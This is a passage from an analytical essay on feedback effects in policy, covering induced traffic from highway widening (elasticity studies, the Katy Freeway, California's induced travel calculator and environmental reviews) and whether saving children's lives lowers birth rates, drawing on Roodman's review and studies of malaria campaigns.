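Real drivers may be less responsive than that. *Welsh Politics, M4, Induced Demand…and AI* (2026) reports that Barr's analysis of American household travel surveys found values of a between 0.3 and 0.5. On the same road with a at 0.5, f is only 0.2. But on a jammed road where b is 3, the same drivers would cancel 60% of the saving. Feedback therefore tends to be largest on the most congested roads, which are also the ones people most want to widen.

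The formula also gives the percentage by which traffic rises when capacity rises by 1%, since ax = ab/(1 + ab). Researchers usually measure this percentage, called the elasticity. If it is 1, traffic grows by the same percentage as capacity, travel times return to their original level, and f is 1.

### The "fundamental law of road congestion"

Measuring the elasticity is hard because traffic also affects where governments build roads. They may build in booming cities to keep up with demand, or in declining ones to create jobs. Either practice will distort a simple comparison of cities.

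Duranton and Turner studied 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, using federal data on the length of interstate highway lanes and the distance driven on them. They estimated the elasticity of distance driven with respect to lane length in three ways. Comparing cities, after allowing for population and geography, gave 0.86. Comparing changes over time gave 1.00. The third method, which they trust most, gave 1.03.

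That method relies on instruments, which here are historical facts that affect how many highways a city has but are otherwise unrelated to how much its residents drive today. Duranton and Turner used the federal highway plan of 1947, the railway network of 1898 and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Many old railway lines became roads, and explorers looked for easy routes that highway engineers later followed. But the railway builders did not choose their routes based on how much people would drive in 2003. The 1947 plan favoured places that were already large, so comparisons based on it are only fair after adjusting for population.

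Used alone as an instrument, the highway plan gives an elasticity of 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75, although the last estimate is imprecise. The combined estimate is 1.03, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 1.25. The data therefore support a large f but don't prove that it is exactly 1.

Duranton and Turner then asked who was doing the extra driving. For a 10% expansion of a typical city's interstates, they estimated these shares of the new traffic:

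| Source | Share of new interstate traffic |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial vehicles | 19–29% |
| More driving by existing households | 9–39% |
| People moving to the city | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

The household range is wide because the travel surveys don't record which roads people used. The low figure applies if households spread their extra driving across all roads, and the high one if they did it all on interstates. The upper figures add up to almost exactly the whole increase, but the lower ones add up to only a third of it, so the breakdown could leave a lot unexplained. The trucks' share is still large given that they made up only 13% of interstate traffic. British planners normally assume that widening a road induces no goods traffic, an assumption Goodwin calls untenable.

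Under the law, new lanes account for only a small part of the traffic growth in the study. Between 1983 and 2003, the average metropolitan area added about 12% to its interstate lanes, while interstate driving rose by 105%. With an elasticity of 1, the new lanes explain about 12 of those 105 percentage points. Most of the rest would have happened without the new lanes, and would have made the old roads slower.

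### Estimates from other places

Later studies of major highways have mostly found similar results. The New Atlantis' *If You Build It, Will They Come?*, an essay by Joseph Lawler, describes several that used their own instruments. A study of 545 European cities, based on old railways and ancient roads, found an elasticity of 1.2. A study of Japan found at least 1, and an American study that used states' influence on transport committees in Congress found about 1. The Welsh essay adds a study of 103 Chinese cities that also found about 1. A 2022 review by the National Center for Sustainable Transportation put the long-run range for highways at 0.77 to 1.34. Taken literally, an elasticity above 1 means that the highway ends up with more traffic per lane than before, which would be backfire if the aim was to relieve congestion.

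Other figures are much lower. RAND's *A review of induced travel demand*, a 2018 evidence review for the UK, put the figure at about 0.2 for whole road networks, based on evidence from American states and the Netherlands. McCahill, in *We don't need to overthink induced demand to act on it*, cites a study of New Jersey's local roads that found 0.1 to 0.3.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Expanding a whole road network by 10% mostly adds quiet streets, where drivers save little time. Interstates carry about 24% of the driving in American urban areas, according to Duranton and Turner, so 10.3% more traffic on them adds about 2.5% to the total, assuming that none of it comes from other roads. An adviser who applied the interstate elasticity of 1 to a city's total traffic would overstate the induced traffic about fourfold.

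An elasticity estimate for the year a road opens should be lower than the long-run figure. Duranton and Turner's observations are ten years apart, so their elasticity describes a city where people have had time to move house. McCahill's rule of thumb is that highway traffic catches up with new capacity "within a few years". Studies before Duranton and Turner's generally found lower elasticities, between 0.3 and 0.7. Timing may not explain the gap, though, because those studies also used less comprehensive data and, in Duranton and Turner's view, did less to separate cause from effect.

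None of the studies Lawler reviews measured speeds directly. Their conclusion that congestion didn't improve is based on traffic growing as fast as the lanes. Some of the new highway traffic may also have moved from other streets, leaving them less busy. Duranton told Lawler that his 2011 results show no shift away from main urban roads, but that his newer research finds drivers moving off residential streets.

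### What the Katy Freeway shows

The most popular example of induced traffic is the Katy Freeway, the part of Interstate 10 that runs west from Houston. Texas spent about $2.8 billion widening it between 2004 and 2008, and it now has up to 26 lanes, counting frontage roads. In the usual account, which Nakhleh (2026) repeats in *Road space, living space, and induced demand*, traffic flowed better at first, but travel times rose by up to 51% within a few years, and the project made congestion worse.

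The 51% is the increase in driving time from downtown to the suburb of Pin Oak between 2011 and 2014. It comes from the research group Houston Tomorrow, whose analysis appears in Streetsblog USA's *The 23-Lane Katy Freeway* (2015). Streetsblog USA's *Lobbyist Holds Up Spectacular Example of the Futility of Widening Highways* (2015) cites figures from the think tank City Observatory, with morning trips taking 30% longer and afternoon trips 55% longer over the same three years. But the wider road opened in 2008, so these figures show that it became slower after it opened, but not whether it was slower than the old road.

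That requires travel times from before the work began. When the project finished, the state announced that the morning trip had fallen from 36 minutes to 21 (Connelly, 2008, *So how is traffic on the Katy Freeway*). The 36-minute figure dated from June 2008, when crews were still working on the road, so it probably exaggerates how slow the old freeway was.

Lawler obtained a better series from David Schrank of the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. Morning traffic into Houston averaged 31 miles per hour in 2002, 40 in 2009 and 35.5 in 2011. At those speeds, the 26 miles that Schrank measured took about 50 minutes in 2002, 39 in 2009 and 44 in 2011. Drivers had lost nearly half of the time savings within two years, but the trip was still faster than in 2002.

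City Observatory's 30% increase shouldn't be added to the 44 minutes, because the two sets of figures don't match even for 2011. Adding it would give 57 minutes for 2014 and make the new road look slower than the old one. City Observatory's morning increase was 25 minutes. If that is 30%, the trip took about 83 minutes in 2011, nearly twice as long as Schrank's speeds imply. The two sets of figures probably describe different trips or different parts of the rush hour.

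Even a complete series wouldn't be enough to calculate f, because we would also need to know how slow the Katy Freeway would have become without the widening. Houston gained 2.5 million people in two decades. In 2011, just as City Observatory's comparison starts, work began on US 290, another main road into the city, and pushed drivers onto the Katy. *IH 10 (Katy Fwy)* (2013), the Mobility Investment Priorities Project's profile of the widened stretch nearest the city, attributes congestion to these diverted drivers, rapid growth in the suburb of Katy and a business district with more than 84,000 employees.

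Subtracting population growth wouldn't solve the problem either. According to the same profile, some of the growth west of Houston happened because the wider road made it easier to reach jobs from further away. The traffic from that growth is induced, and an analyst who subtracted all population growth would remove it too.

Comparing widened roads with similar roads that weren't widened would help in estimating induced traffic. For about two decades, Britain's highways agency instead compared the traffic on new roads with the original forecasts. Those forecasts were usually too high, so a road could attract plenty of new traffic and still appear to have induced very little. Goodwin wants the agency to recalculate its past results using comparable roads.

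Widening the Katy Freeway didn't end its congestion. The widened stretch nearest the city ranked 21st among Texas's most congested roads in 2013, and Community Impact's *Katy area roadways ranked among 100 most congested in annual statewide report* (2023) puts it at 21st again for 2022, with 2.72 million hours of delay a year, up from 2.18 million. But an adviser who wants to estimate how much of that congestion comes from induced traffic should rely on the studies of hundreds of cities and use Houston only as an illustration.

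### Do the extra trips count as a benefit?

Schrank told Lawler that the most important result in Houston was that the wider freeway carried 35% more traffic. Many economists would agree that a road can fill up and still be useful, since its drivers chose to be there. Several experts Lawler interviewed prefer the term "latent demand", because the new lanes serve people who already wanted to travel but were put off by traffic. These people can now reach more jobs, and employers can choose from more workers. Goodwin, who is much more critical of road building, accepts that induced travellers always benefit from their own trips.

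How much the new drivers benefit depends on how sensitive drivers are to time. In a 2009 version of their paper, Duranton and Turner found city-level demand for driving to be "very elastic", meaning that a small time saving attracts a lot of traffic. If so, most of the new drivers were close to indifferent between driving and whatever they did before. In the extreme case where f is 1 because demand is perfectly elastic, the road carries more trips, but nobody saves time and the new trips are worth no more to the drivers than the time they take. Goodwin considers this unrealistic, since people differ in what they will put up with. But it is hard to argue both that demand is nearly that elastic and that the extra trips are very valuable.

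Induced drivers also delay everybody else, without being charged for it. In the worked example, the 400 new drivers gain 400 trip-minutes in total, but they add 1.33 minutes to each of the 2,000 existing drivers' trips, or 2,667 trip-minutes. A government advisory committee on which Goodwin sat found in 1994 that the delay usually far outweighs the new drivers' benefit. The widening in the example still has a net benefit of 4,400 trip-minutes, before counting its construction cost, but the benefit would be larger if the 400 new drivers had not made the trip.

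A toll could make drivers take these delays into account. If the city leaves the old road as it is and charges each driver the equivalent of 6.7 minutes of their time, traffic falls from 2,000 trips to 1,333 and the travel time falls from 20 minutes to 16.7. Counting the toll revenue as a benefit to the public, the total gain is about 3,300 trip-minutes, three-quarters of what the widening achieves. However, with the toll included, each trip now costs drivers the equivalent of 23.3 minutes, so they are worse off unless the city gives them some of the money back. This helps explain why such tolls are unpopular. Duranton and Turner end their paper by calling congestion pricing the main remaining candidate for reducing congestion. Solo drivers in the four middle lanes of the Katy Freeway already pay a toll that rises with traffic.

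Drivers also harm other people through pollution, noise and crashes. In the example, this would cancel the whole benefit of the widening if each of the 400 extra trips did harm worth 11 minutes of a driver's time. That may be unlikely for a short trip. But when f is close to 1, drivers save very little time, and even modest harm from the extra traffic can make the project a net loss.

Sprawl is harder to value. Families who move further out benefit from cheaper or larger houses, but they also face long drives for as long as they live there, and the city may struggle to serve scattered suburbs with buses or trains. A calculation based on one road and one morning peak leaves out these effects.

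### Rail and cycle tracks

New railways and cycle tracks also attract users, and the extra use is usually the purpose of the project. McCahill describes a study of 11 British regions over 19 years that linked a 10% increase in light rail track to 8–9% more light rail travel, a larger response than it found for highways. A 10% increase in cycle track was associated with only about 0.5% more cycling. Some of the study's results were not statistically significant, and cities tend to build light rail where they expect passengers, so the track may not have caused all of the increase. The lead author, Hugh Thomas, expects similar results in countries with travel patterns like Britain's. But he found differences between British regions, and he told Streetsblog USA (*Confirmed non driving infrastructure creates induced demand too*, 2026) that extrapolating "might not be completely legitimate in all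 cases".

Rail can gain passengers without reducing the number of cars on the road. If some drivers switch to the train, the road becomes a little quicker, and other people start driving for the same reasons that they fill a new lane. Duranton and Turner tested this using bus services and a broader measure that included trains. They found no evidence that cities with more public transport had less traffic on their interstates. A new light rail line can therefore attract plenty of passengers and be well worth building for them, even if its f for reducing traffic is close to 1.

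## California's requirement to forecast induced traffic

American road planners knew about induced traffic for decades before any state made them forecast it. Rodier, Gibb and Zhang (2025), in *Sensitivity Testing of Induced Highway Travel*, describe complaints dating back to the 1970s about how official traffic models handle it. In 2013 California passed a law that eventually led Caltrans, the state's transport department, to require forecasts of induced traffic for most projects that add lanes to state highways. This is a useful precedent for AI policy advisers because human experts had often left out a feedback effect they knew about until the state required them to include it.

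### What traffic models leave out

Planners forecast traffic with a travel demand model, a computer simulation of the trips people make in a region on a typical day. The traditional kind has four steps. It estimates how many trips start and end in each neighbourhood, matches starting points with destinations, splits the trips between cars and other ways of travelling, and assigns the car trips to roads. Only the last step shows how congested the roads will be, but the choices modelled in the earlier steps depend on congestion. The modeller therefore has to guess the travel times, run the model, feed the new times back into the earlier steps and repeat until the times barely change.

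Many traffic models forecast only part of induced traffic. *Failing to Account for Induced Traffic, Even When the Public Demands It* (Litman, 2020) quotes a paper by Jamey Volker and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, on what the models omit. Many account for people switching from buses and trains to driving when a road gets faster, but few account for people choosing more distant destinations or making extra trips.

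The slowest response to a wider road, families and businesses moving, is the hardest to include in a forecast. Planners usually enter future homes and jobs as fixed numbers, and often use the same numbers whether or not the road is widened. According to *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method* (Volker and Handy, 2025), no model used in California captures this response well enough to assess an individual project.

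### The Sacramento test

Rodier and colleagues tested SACSIM19, the Sacramento region's model, which is more advanced than most. It is an activity-based model that simulates a day's itinerary for each resident instead of counting trips between neighbourhoods. The researchers took the 2016 road network, which had about 11,900 lane-miles (a lane-mile is one lane, one mile long), and added a lane to highway segments where rush-hour traffic exceeded capacity. Lane-miles rose by 1.09% and driving by 1.07%, an elasticity of 0.98.

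They also varied the number of times the model fed travel times back to the simulated residents:

| Passes through the model | Elasticity of driving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 (the normal setting) | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.02 |

Stopping after one pass is like stopping the one-road example in the previous section at 16.7 minutes, before anyone has responded to the faster trip. A model with the right equations can therefore still miss nine-tenths of the induced traffic if its run ends too early. Most working models once made only one or two passes, according to a 2007 review cited by Rodier and colleagues, although Sacramento's planners had been feeding travel times back since 1994.

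The elasticity of 0.98 nearly matches Duranton and Turner's long-run estimate for interstates, but the match doesn't show that SACSIM19 captures long-run responses, because the model keeps homes and jobs fixed. The elasticity was probably that high because all the new lanes went to badly congested roads. When planners changed roads across the whole region, it was only about 0.1.

The two elasticities also cover different roads, since Duranton and Turner measured interstate traffic and the Sacramento test covered the whole network. Each new lane-mile in the test produced about 4,900 extra miles of driving a day. The calculator that Caltrans now recommends predicts about 21,200 for a new interstate lane-mile in the San Francisco area. If Sacramento's new lanes were interstates, the two methods would agree only if the region's existing interstates were less than a quarter as busy as San Francisco's.

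Forecasts can also be distorted by random variation, because SACSIM19 simulates each resident's choices partly at random. Ten runs with identical roads produced totals for the region's driving that ranged from 0.06% below to 0.09% above the baseline. A project that adds six lane-miles would raise that total by only about 0.05%, even at an elasticity of 1, so a single run could easily hide the effect or double it. In a review for Caltrans, the consultancy Fehr & Peers (2025) examined forecasts for four recent highway projects and found that analysts seldom test for this noise.

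### Five environmental reviews

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to disclose the significant environmental harm a project would do and to reduce it where feasible. In *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel*, Volker, Lee and Handy (2021) checked the documents agencies had prepared under this law for five highway expansions.

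Two of the documents did not discuss induced travel. The only two detailed analyses were in replies to public comments, not in the original assessments. Three documents estimated the extra driving, but all three estimates were lower than what the researchers calculated from published elasticities, and two were about a tenth as large.

The widening of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles was one of the two projects without an estimate. Its planners left induced travel out of the draft. They discussed it in the final version after members of the public raised it, but still didn't acknowledge that their own project could add traffic. In an interview in Streetsblog's *California Freeway Expansion Projects Induce Travel*, Volker and colleagues estimated the added traffic at 87.8 million miles a year.

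The study covered only five projects, and the researchers compared the official estimates with forecasts from a calculator they had built, rather than with traffic counts. These limits weaken the evidence on how far the estimates fell short, but not the finding that some agencies left out induced traffic entirely.

An environmental review depends on the difference between two traffic forecasts, one with the new lanes and one without, so planners can overestimate total traffic and still underestimate how much the lanes add. McCahill, in *USDOT could advance travel modeling and help planners account for induced demand*, cites a study of nearly 1,300 projects in which actual traffic was about 6% lower than forecast on average. If planners assume too much suburban growth in both forecasts, both totals will be too high and the existing road will look certain to jam, but the difference between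 the forecasts can still be far too small. Volker and Handy describe another study of hundreds of projects, which found that traffic on those that added capacity was higher than forecast on average.

### Senate Bill 743

Californian agencies used to judge a project's effect on traffic mainly by "level of service", a measure of how freely cars move. More delay for drivers counted as environmental harm. A block of flats near a railway station could look harmful because it added cars to nearby junctions, while a wider motorway could look like an improvement.

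Senate Bill 743, which became law in September 2013, required the state's planning office to replace this measure with one that would encourage lower emissions and alternatives to driving. Under the law, counting miles driven was only one option, as the law firm JMBM (2013) noted. Later rules still let agencies choose their own measure for road projects, and Caltrans chose miles driven for state highways. The duty to forecast induced traffic on those highways therefore comes from the department's guidance, first published in 2020, and not directly from the statute.

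A city widening its own street has more freedom to choose its traffic measure. But Volker and colleagues told Streetsblog that an agency using a different measure must still count induced driving when it assesses air pollution and climate effects. They said leaving it out could expose the project to a lawsuit.

The 2020 guidance gave analysts in urban counties two main options. They could use the Davis researchers' calculator or a travel demand model that passed a checklist and came within 20% of the calculator's answer. The checklist requires a model's forecasts of homes and jobs to change with travel times, and Volker and Handy say that effectively no model in California passes. Analysts can still use a model that fails if they first adjust it to match the calculator.

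### The induced travel calculator

NCST's *Background on Induced Travel*, from the research centre that publishes the calculator, gives the formula:

extra miles driven = percentage increase in lane-miles × existing miles driven × elasticity

The user enters the type of road, its location and the number of new lane-miles. For interstates, the calculator uses data for the whole metropolitan area and an elasticity of 1. For other freeways and main roads, it uses county data and an elasticity of 0.75.

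Analysts working on a toll lane for Interstate 680, east of San Francisco, entered 6.41 lane-miles. The calculator estimated 49.6 million extra miles a year, or 135,890 a day. When the elasticity is 1, the formula simply multiplies the new lane-miles by the average traffic on existing ones, which here is about 7.74 million miles a year:

6.41 × 7.74 million = 49.6 million

The calculator therefore assumes that new interstate lanes will end up as busy as the old ones. Its published margin of plus or minus 20% gives a range of about 40 million to 60 million miles. At Streetsblog's rate of 0.466 tons of greenhouse gases per 1,000 miles, the central estimate comes to about 23,000 tons a year.

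The calculator can't handle lane removals or conversions, and it doesn't cover 21 rural counties. It estimates traffic three to ten years after a road opens, but not earlier. It also doesn't show which streets the new traffic will use or how fast it will move, which analysts need to know to estimate local air pollution.

Caltrans also lets analysts leave out trucks, because the state's rules define miles driven in terms of cars. Caltrans' *Q&A* (2025), a set of replies to comments on its guidance, says analysts may subtract 0.29 from the interstate elasticity, which would reduce the I-680 estimate to about 35 million miles. The 0.29 is the top of Duranton and Turner's range for trucks' share of new interstate traffic. Critics objected that agencies rarely report truck shares near 29% when they estimate air pollution from the same roads. Caltrans replied that the 29% is trucks' share of new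 traffic, while the pollution estimates use their share of all traffic. That is a fair answer, but choosing the top of the range still makes every project's impact look smaller.

### How the I-680 analysts adjusted their model

The planners of the I-680 toll lane needed more detail than the calculator could give, so they adjusted the county's four-step model to match the calculator's estimate. They added an imaginary ordinary lane of 6.41 miles and increased the number of trips in proportion to the time drivers saved. After three attempts, the model's estimate of induced traffic was within 1.9% of the calculator's. They then used the same adjustment for the toll lanes they wanted to build.

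For about 7.5 lane-miles of toll lane, the adjusted model predicted at most 102,985 extra miles of driving a day. That is about 35% less than the roughly 159,000 the calculator would give, but well above the model's prediction without the adjustment.

The gap arose mainly because the analysts assumed that tolls would limit traffic in the new lane, so drivers would save less time overall than with an ordinary lane. Volker and Handy find little support for this plausible assumption. They cite a study of four Californian expansions in which the short-run elasticity was 0.33 to 0.84 for the three projects that included carpool or toll lanes, and 0.15 for the one that added only ordinary lanes. Four projects are too few to show that toll lanes induce more traffic than ordinary lanes, but they give no reason to assume that toll lanes induce much less. The analysts also appear to have added trips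 only during rush hours, although their model predicted time savings at other times of day.

### Does one elasticity fit every road?

Local agencies' main complaint is that the calculator ignores local conditions. A new interstate lane in central Oakland gets the same prediction per mile as one at the edge of the metropolitan area. In comments that Caltrans published in 2025, agencies called the 20% rule arbitrary and said it effectively forced everyone to use the calculator. They also thought it unrealistic to expect an academic study explaining why a particular road differs from the average.

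Mark Hansen and Yuanlin Huang, whose work supports the calculator, similarly cautioned in a 1997 paper against assuming that their elasticities apply "equally to every urban region, let alone to any particular project" (quoted by NADO, an association of regional development organisations, 2025).

There are good reasons to expect the elasticity to vary. The formula in the previous section predicts that a widening will induce more traffic where congestion is worse. Rodier and colleagues report tests of a newer draft of the Sacramento model in which the elasticity ranged from 0.18 on a moderately congested street to 2.75 on a severely congested highway. But most of those expansions were so small that random variation could explain much of the spread. A 2023 study that Volker and Handy cite suggests that elasticities may instead be lower in more congested metropolitan areas. The Davis researchers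 concluded in *Updating the Induced Travel Calculator* (2022) that they didn't have enough evidence to vary the elasticity by congestion or lane type, or between urban and rural areas.

That makes the average a sensible starting point, but not necessarily accurate for a particular road. The 20% range reflects disagreement among studies about the average effect, so the uncertainty for a single project is probably wider. Caltrans has softened its rule in response. The second edition of its guidance, released in September 2025, lets analysts use a model whose estimate differs from the calculator's by more than 20% if they disclose the model's weaknesses and discuss the difference.

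None of the Caltrans projects that had used the calculator had been built by then, so nobody had tested it against their results. Caltrans is paying for research on some of the disputed numbers, including the truck adjustment and the 0.75 elasticity. The researchers are also studying whether lane-miles are the right measure for bridges and tunnels, where a short new lane can clear a bottleneck affecting a much longer stretch of road. In a May 2026 research note, Caltrans scheduled interim reports on the first two questions for the autumn.

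### What happened to the projects

The rules have changed forecasts more clearly than they have changed what California builds. Caltrans treats any increase in driving from a highway project as significant and expects planners to offset it where feasible, for example by paying for bus services or housing near jobs. But under CEQA, an agency can still approve a project whose effects it can't fully offset.

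The widening of Interstate 80 between Davis and Sacramento is going ahead on this basis. In ITS-Davis' *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions*, Susan Handy, who helped create the calculator, says work has begun on adding a fourth lane in each direction, though legal action could still stop it. She thinks better forecasts might not change decisions about such projects, but argues for them mainly because the public has a right to know how long the relief from congestion will last.

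Handy calls the system of offsets circular. The wider road reduces congestion, at least for a while, so fewer drivers have a reason to switch to the buses meant to offset the widening. Yet the money for the buses may be available only because of the widening. Duranton and Turner's finding that public transport doesn't reduce interstate traffic makes these offsets look even weaker. When a commenter pointed out the conflict, Caltrans replied that it had cited the finding in its guidance only to explain how the calculator works, not to claim that public transport fails to reduce driving.

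The rules also encourage planners to redesign projects. Caltrans generally exempts from forecasting extra lanes of less than a mile between junctions and projects that turn an ordinary lane into a toll lane. One of the I-680 options would convert existing lanes instead of adding new toll lane-miles. This could reduce induced traffic, but planners could also use the exemption for short lanes to avoid a forecast. Under the 2025 guidance, planners should therefore consider the combined effect of several short lanes that join up and work like one long one.

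As of late 2026, the second edition remains the basis for forecasts on state highways. The calculator now has traffic data for 2022 to 2024, and since January 2026 projects without a completed analysis have had to use data from the latest year. Caltrans is working on separate guidance for rural areas.

Minnesota and Colorado have adopted similar requirements. Colorado's 2021 rule sets targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions across whole transport plans, so planners can offset a road that adds emissions with projects that reduce them. Minnesota's 2023 law required officials to check each expansion of a major state highway against the state's targets for emissions and driving, and to change, offset or drop any that didn't fit.

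### Why planners left the feedback out

Some of the omissions are due to gaps in knowledge. Researchers took decades to separate the traffic that new roads create from the growth that leads governments to build them, and they still know little about how the effect varies from road to road. These gaps could excuse an uncertain estimate, but not a failure to mention induced travel at all.

The models' limits explain more of the low estimates. An analyst whose model kept homes, jobs and destinations fixed would underestimate induced traffic without meaning to. Running the model through more passes took more computing time, and a usable model of where people would move was even harder to build. The calculator, which an AI adviser could use in seconds, avoids much of this work by replacing the missing feedback loops with an average effect measured on real roads.

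Incentives are harder to prove, but some omissions are difficult to explain without them. Projects scored better on level of service if they sped up traffic, so agencies had little reason to look for an effect that would undo the improvement. Volker and colleagues told Streetsblog that the studies' reliance on regional averages also gave a project's supporters "a veneer of plausible deniability", because they could say that their road was different. In the reviews of the five highways, the detailed analysis appeared only after members of the public asked for it.

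A better tool doesn't remove these incentives. The I-680 analysts used the calculator as the guidance recommends, then made assumptions about tolls and rush hours that lowered its estimate. Volker and Handy don't suggest that the analysts lowered it deliberately. They could identify the assumptions because the analysts had published each step of their method and the calculator's original estimate.

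## Child survival: what happens to births and population

Road planners often left out a real feedback effect, whereas many people warn of one in child health without checking how large it is. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. His argument implies that saving children in poor countries with vaccines and mosquito nets leaves more people to share the same land and food, which makes everyone poorer and undoes the gain. Donors sometimes raise this worry with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities.

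The usual reply is that parents have fewer children once they expect them to survive. The Swedish health researcher Hans Rosling said in 2010 that population growth would stop only if more children survived. In 2014 the Gates Foundation listed "Saving lives leads to over-population" among the myths that hold back progress for the poor.

### Births averted per death averted

Let b be the number of births averted for each child death averted. Then

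net population change = deaths averted × (1 − b)

For a programme that averts 1,000 child deaths:

| b | Births averted | Net population change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | +500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | −200 |

Malthusians assume that b is well below 1, while Rosling's claim requires it to be above 1. If b is negative, births rise, and the population grows by more than the number of lives saved. In calculating population size, b has the same role as the feedback fraction f has elsewhere, but it doesn't reduce the number of children saved.

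The formula is exact if "deaths averted" means the total fall in child deaths, including deaths that don't happen because there are fewer births. If it means only the children a programme saves directly, the formula slightly overstates the offset, because some of the children who were never born would have died young. Where one child in ten dies, it takes about 1.1 averted births to reduce the number of future adults by one.

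### Why births respond

Parents who want three children and lose one may have another. If the child lives, they don't. This effect can appear within a year or two, but only if couples want a particular family size and have some way to stop when they reach it. It can't push b above 1, since parents replace each lost child at most once.

Parents may also have extra children as insurance, especially if they will depend on their children in old age. In developing countries as a group, the chance of dying before age five fell from 25% in the early 1950s to 7% in the late 2000s. Suppose a couple wants at least a 95% chance that one child will survive. At the old death rate they need three births, and at the new one they need two. Their expected number of child deaths falls from 0.75 to 0.14, so there are 0.61 averted deaths for each averted birth, and b is about 1.6. Insurance can therefore make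 population fall when survival improves. But parents first have to notice that fewer children are dying and believe this will last, which may take many years.

Breastfeeding affects births much faster and without any decision about family size. It tends to suppress ovulation, so a mother whose baby dies and who stops breastfeeding can become pregnant again sooner. If births normally come 30 months apart and a death brings the next one forward by 10 months, the mother has time for a third of another birth, and saving the baby removes that extra time. Saving a four-year-old usually has no such effect because the child has already been weaned.

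Finally, parents may have fewer children and invest more in each. Malaria harms children's learning, so a healthier child gets more out of school, and parents may prefer two educated children to four uneducated ones. However, lower mortality also means fewer births for each child who survives, which could lead parents to want a larger family. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Malaria Eradication in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kim, 2025) models both effects. In the model, a lower risk of death alone raises births, and a lower risk of illness reduces them.

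### Roodman's review for GiveWell

GiveWell asked the economist David Roodman to review the evidence. In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), he concluded that b varies from place to place and is rarely above 1.

The raw figures suggest a much larger b. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, while the number of children a woman could expect to lose before age 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.21. Dividing the fall in births by the fall in deaths gives a b of about 2. Comparing countries with each other in 1990 gives about 4, and one well-known statistical study implies more than 5.

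Roodman doubts that a family would have four or five extra children because it lost one. Having fewer births also reduces child deaths, since a woman with fewer children has fewer who could die and can give each more food and attention. Education, rising incomes and contraception reduce both births and deaths. Kenya, which promoted family planning early, cut births per woman from 7.6 to 5.0 between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, while in neighbouring Uganda they fell only from 7.1 to 6.7. If b is at most 1, the fall in child deaths explains at most 1.6 of the 3.4 fewer births per woman.

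He gives more weight to studies that track what happens to births after deaths change:

| Setting | What researchers compared | b |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mostly rich countries, 1900–1999 | National birth rates after unexpected changes in death rates | 0.8 after a generation |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 1963–1999 | Births in families that did and didn't lose a newborn | 0.37–0.52 |
| Navrongo, northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | Whether mothers had another child after a death | About 0 |

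For the Indian estimate, researchers built a statistical model from the histories of about 30,000 births and simulated each mother's life with and without the links between newborn deaths and later births. Mothers had 4.13 children on average with all the links and 3.99 without them. Roodman divided the difference by the number of newborn deaths to get the upper figure, and counted only the births that followed a death in the same family to get the lower one. He warns that the true b could be half as large, because families that lose newborns probably lose older children too, and the calculation leaves those deaths out.

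The evidence from Ghana is weaker. The study covers 43,000 women, but the only write-up Roodman could find was an unfinished three-page paper. The researchers also seem to have measured whether another birth followed, not how soon, so they could have missed the effect of breastfeeding.

That effect is large in Bangladesh, where researchers repeatedly visited 8,000 women between 1982 and 1993. The death of a newborn multiplied the mother's monthly chance of becoming pregnant by about 60, while the death of an older child multiplied it by about 6. Mothers who would later lose a child also became pregnant sooner. A future death can't cause an earlier pregnancy, so poverty or something else must have been raising both the chance of pregnancy and the risk of a child dying. A study that doesn't allow for this will overestimate b.

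No study in the review randomised which families received protection, so Roodman combined this patchy evidence with his knowledge of family planning. Where women have about two births each, he thinks b is close to 1, because most couples have a family size in mind and can keep to it. For Niger and Mali, where few couples limit births, he suggests 0.33 to 0.5, mostly because of breastfeeding. Saving 1,000 children would therefore add roughly 500 to 670 people in Niger or Mali, but very few where women have about two births each. Since most developing countries have been moving towards two births per woman, an adviser that automatically warned of population growth would often be wrong.

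### What happened after disease campaigns

Campaigns against a single disease are a better test because they often reduce deaths suddenly and for reasons unrelated to local birth rates. But they also make adults healthier, which can raise births directly.

Sri Lanka began spraying houses with the insecticide DDT in the 1940s and nearly eliminated malaria. *The Impact of Malaria Eradication on Fertility* (Lucas, 2013) uses the birth histories of 6,810 women to compare districts where malaria had been common with those where it had been rare. In a district where half the children had once shown signs of malaria, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year rose by roughly 10 percentage points relative to a district with none. The increase was clearest in first births, which fits the biology, because malaria causes miscarriages and stillbirths mainly in first pregnancies.

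The largest recent campaign, Roll Back Malaria, distributed insecticide-treated bed nets across Africa in the 2000s. Three studies of it appear to disagree about its effect on births.

Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, combined birth histories from 35 countries with maps of malaria and net use. They compared regions by how much malaria they had in 2000 and how many people later slept under nets. In an average region, the nets cut the risk of dying before age five from 10.5% to 9.3%. They also raised the fertility rate by 0.71 births per woman, from a base of 5.12.

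That is nearly 12 extra births for each death averted, far too many to reflect how parents respond to survival. Part of the explanation may be that demographers calculate the fertility rate by adding up one year's births across women of all ages. If many women have a planned baby a year early, the rate rises sharply even though nobody ends up with a larger family. Wilde and colleagues found that the effect lasted one to three years and then turned negative. Women also reported more sexual activity after the nets arrived, and there were some signs that they could conceive more easily, although they used more contraception and fewer of them wanted another child.

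A simpler comparison of regions before and after the campaign began also suggests that births respond to child survival. Among women without a primary education, child mortality fell by 8.1% and births fell by 0.2 per woman. Among more educated women, mortality fell by only 1.4% and births rose by 0.23.

Kuecken, Thuilliez and Valfort (2021), in *Disease and Human Capital Accumulation*, found that an anti-malaria campaign across 27 African countries lowered the probability of infant death by 1 percentage point and the probability of a birth by 0.4 percentage points, and gave children 0.4 more years of schooling. They measured exposure by combining an area's original malaria risk with the money spent on the campaign during each person's lifetime. Dividing the fall in births by the fall in infant deaths would not give b, because the birth figure is per woman and the death figure is per baby.

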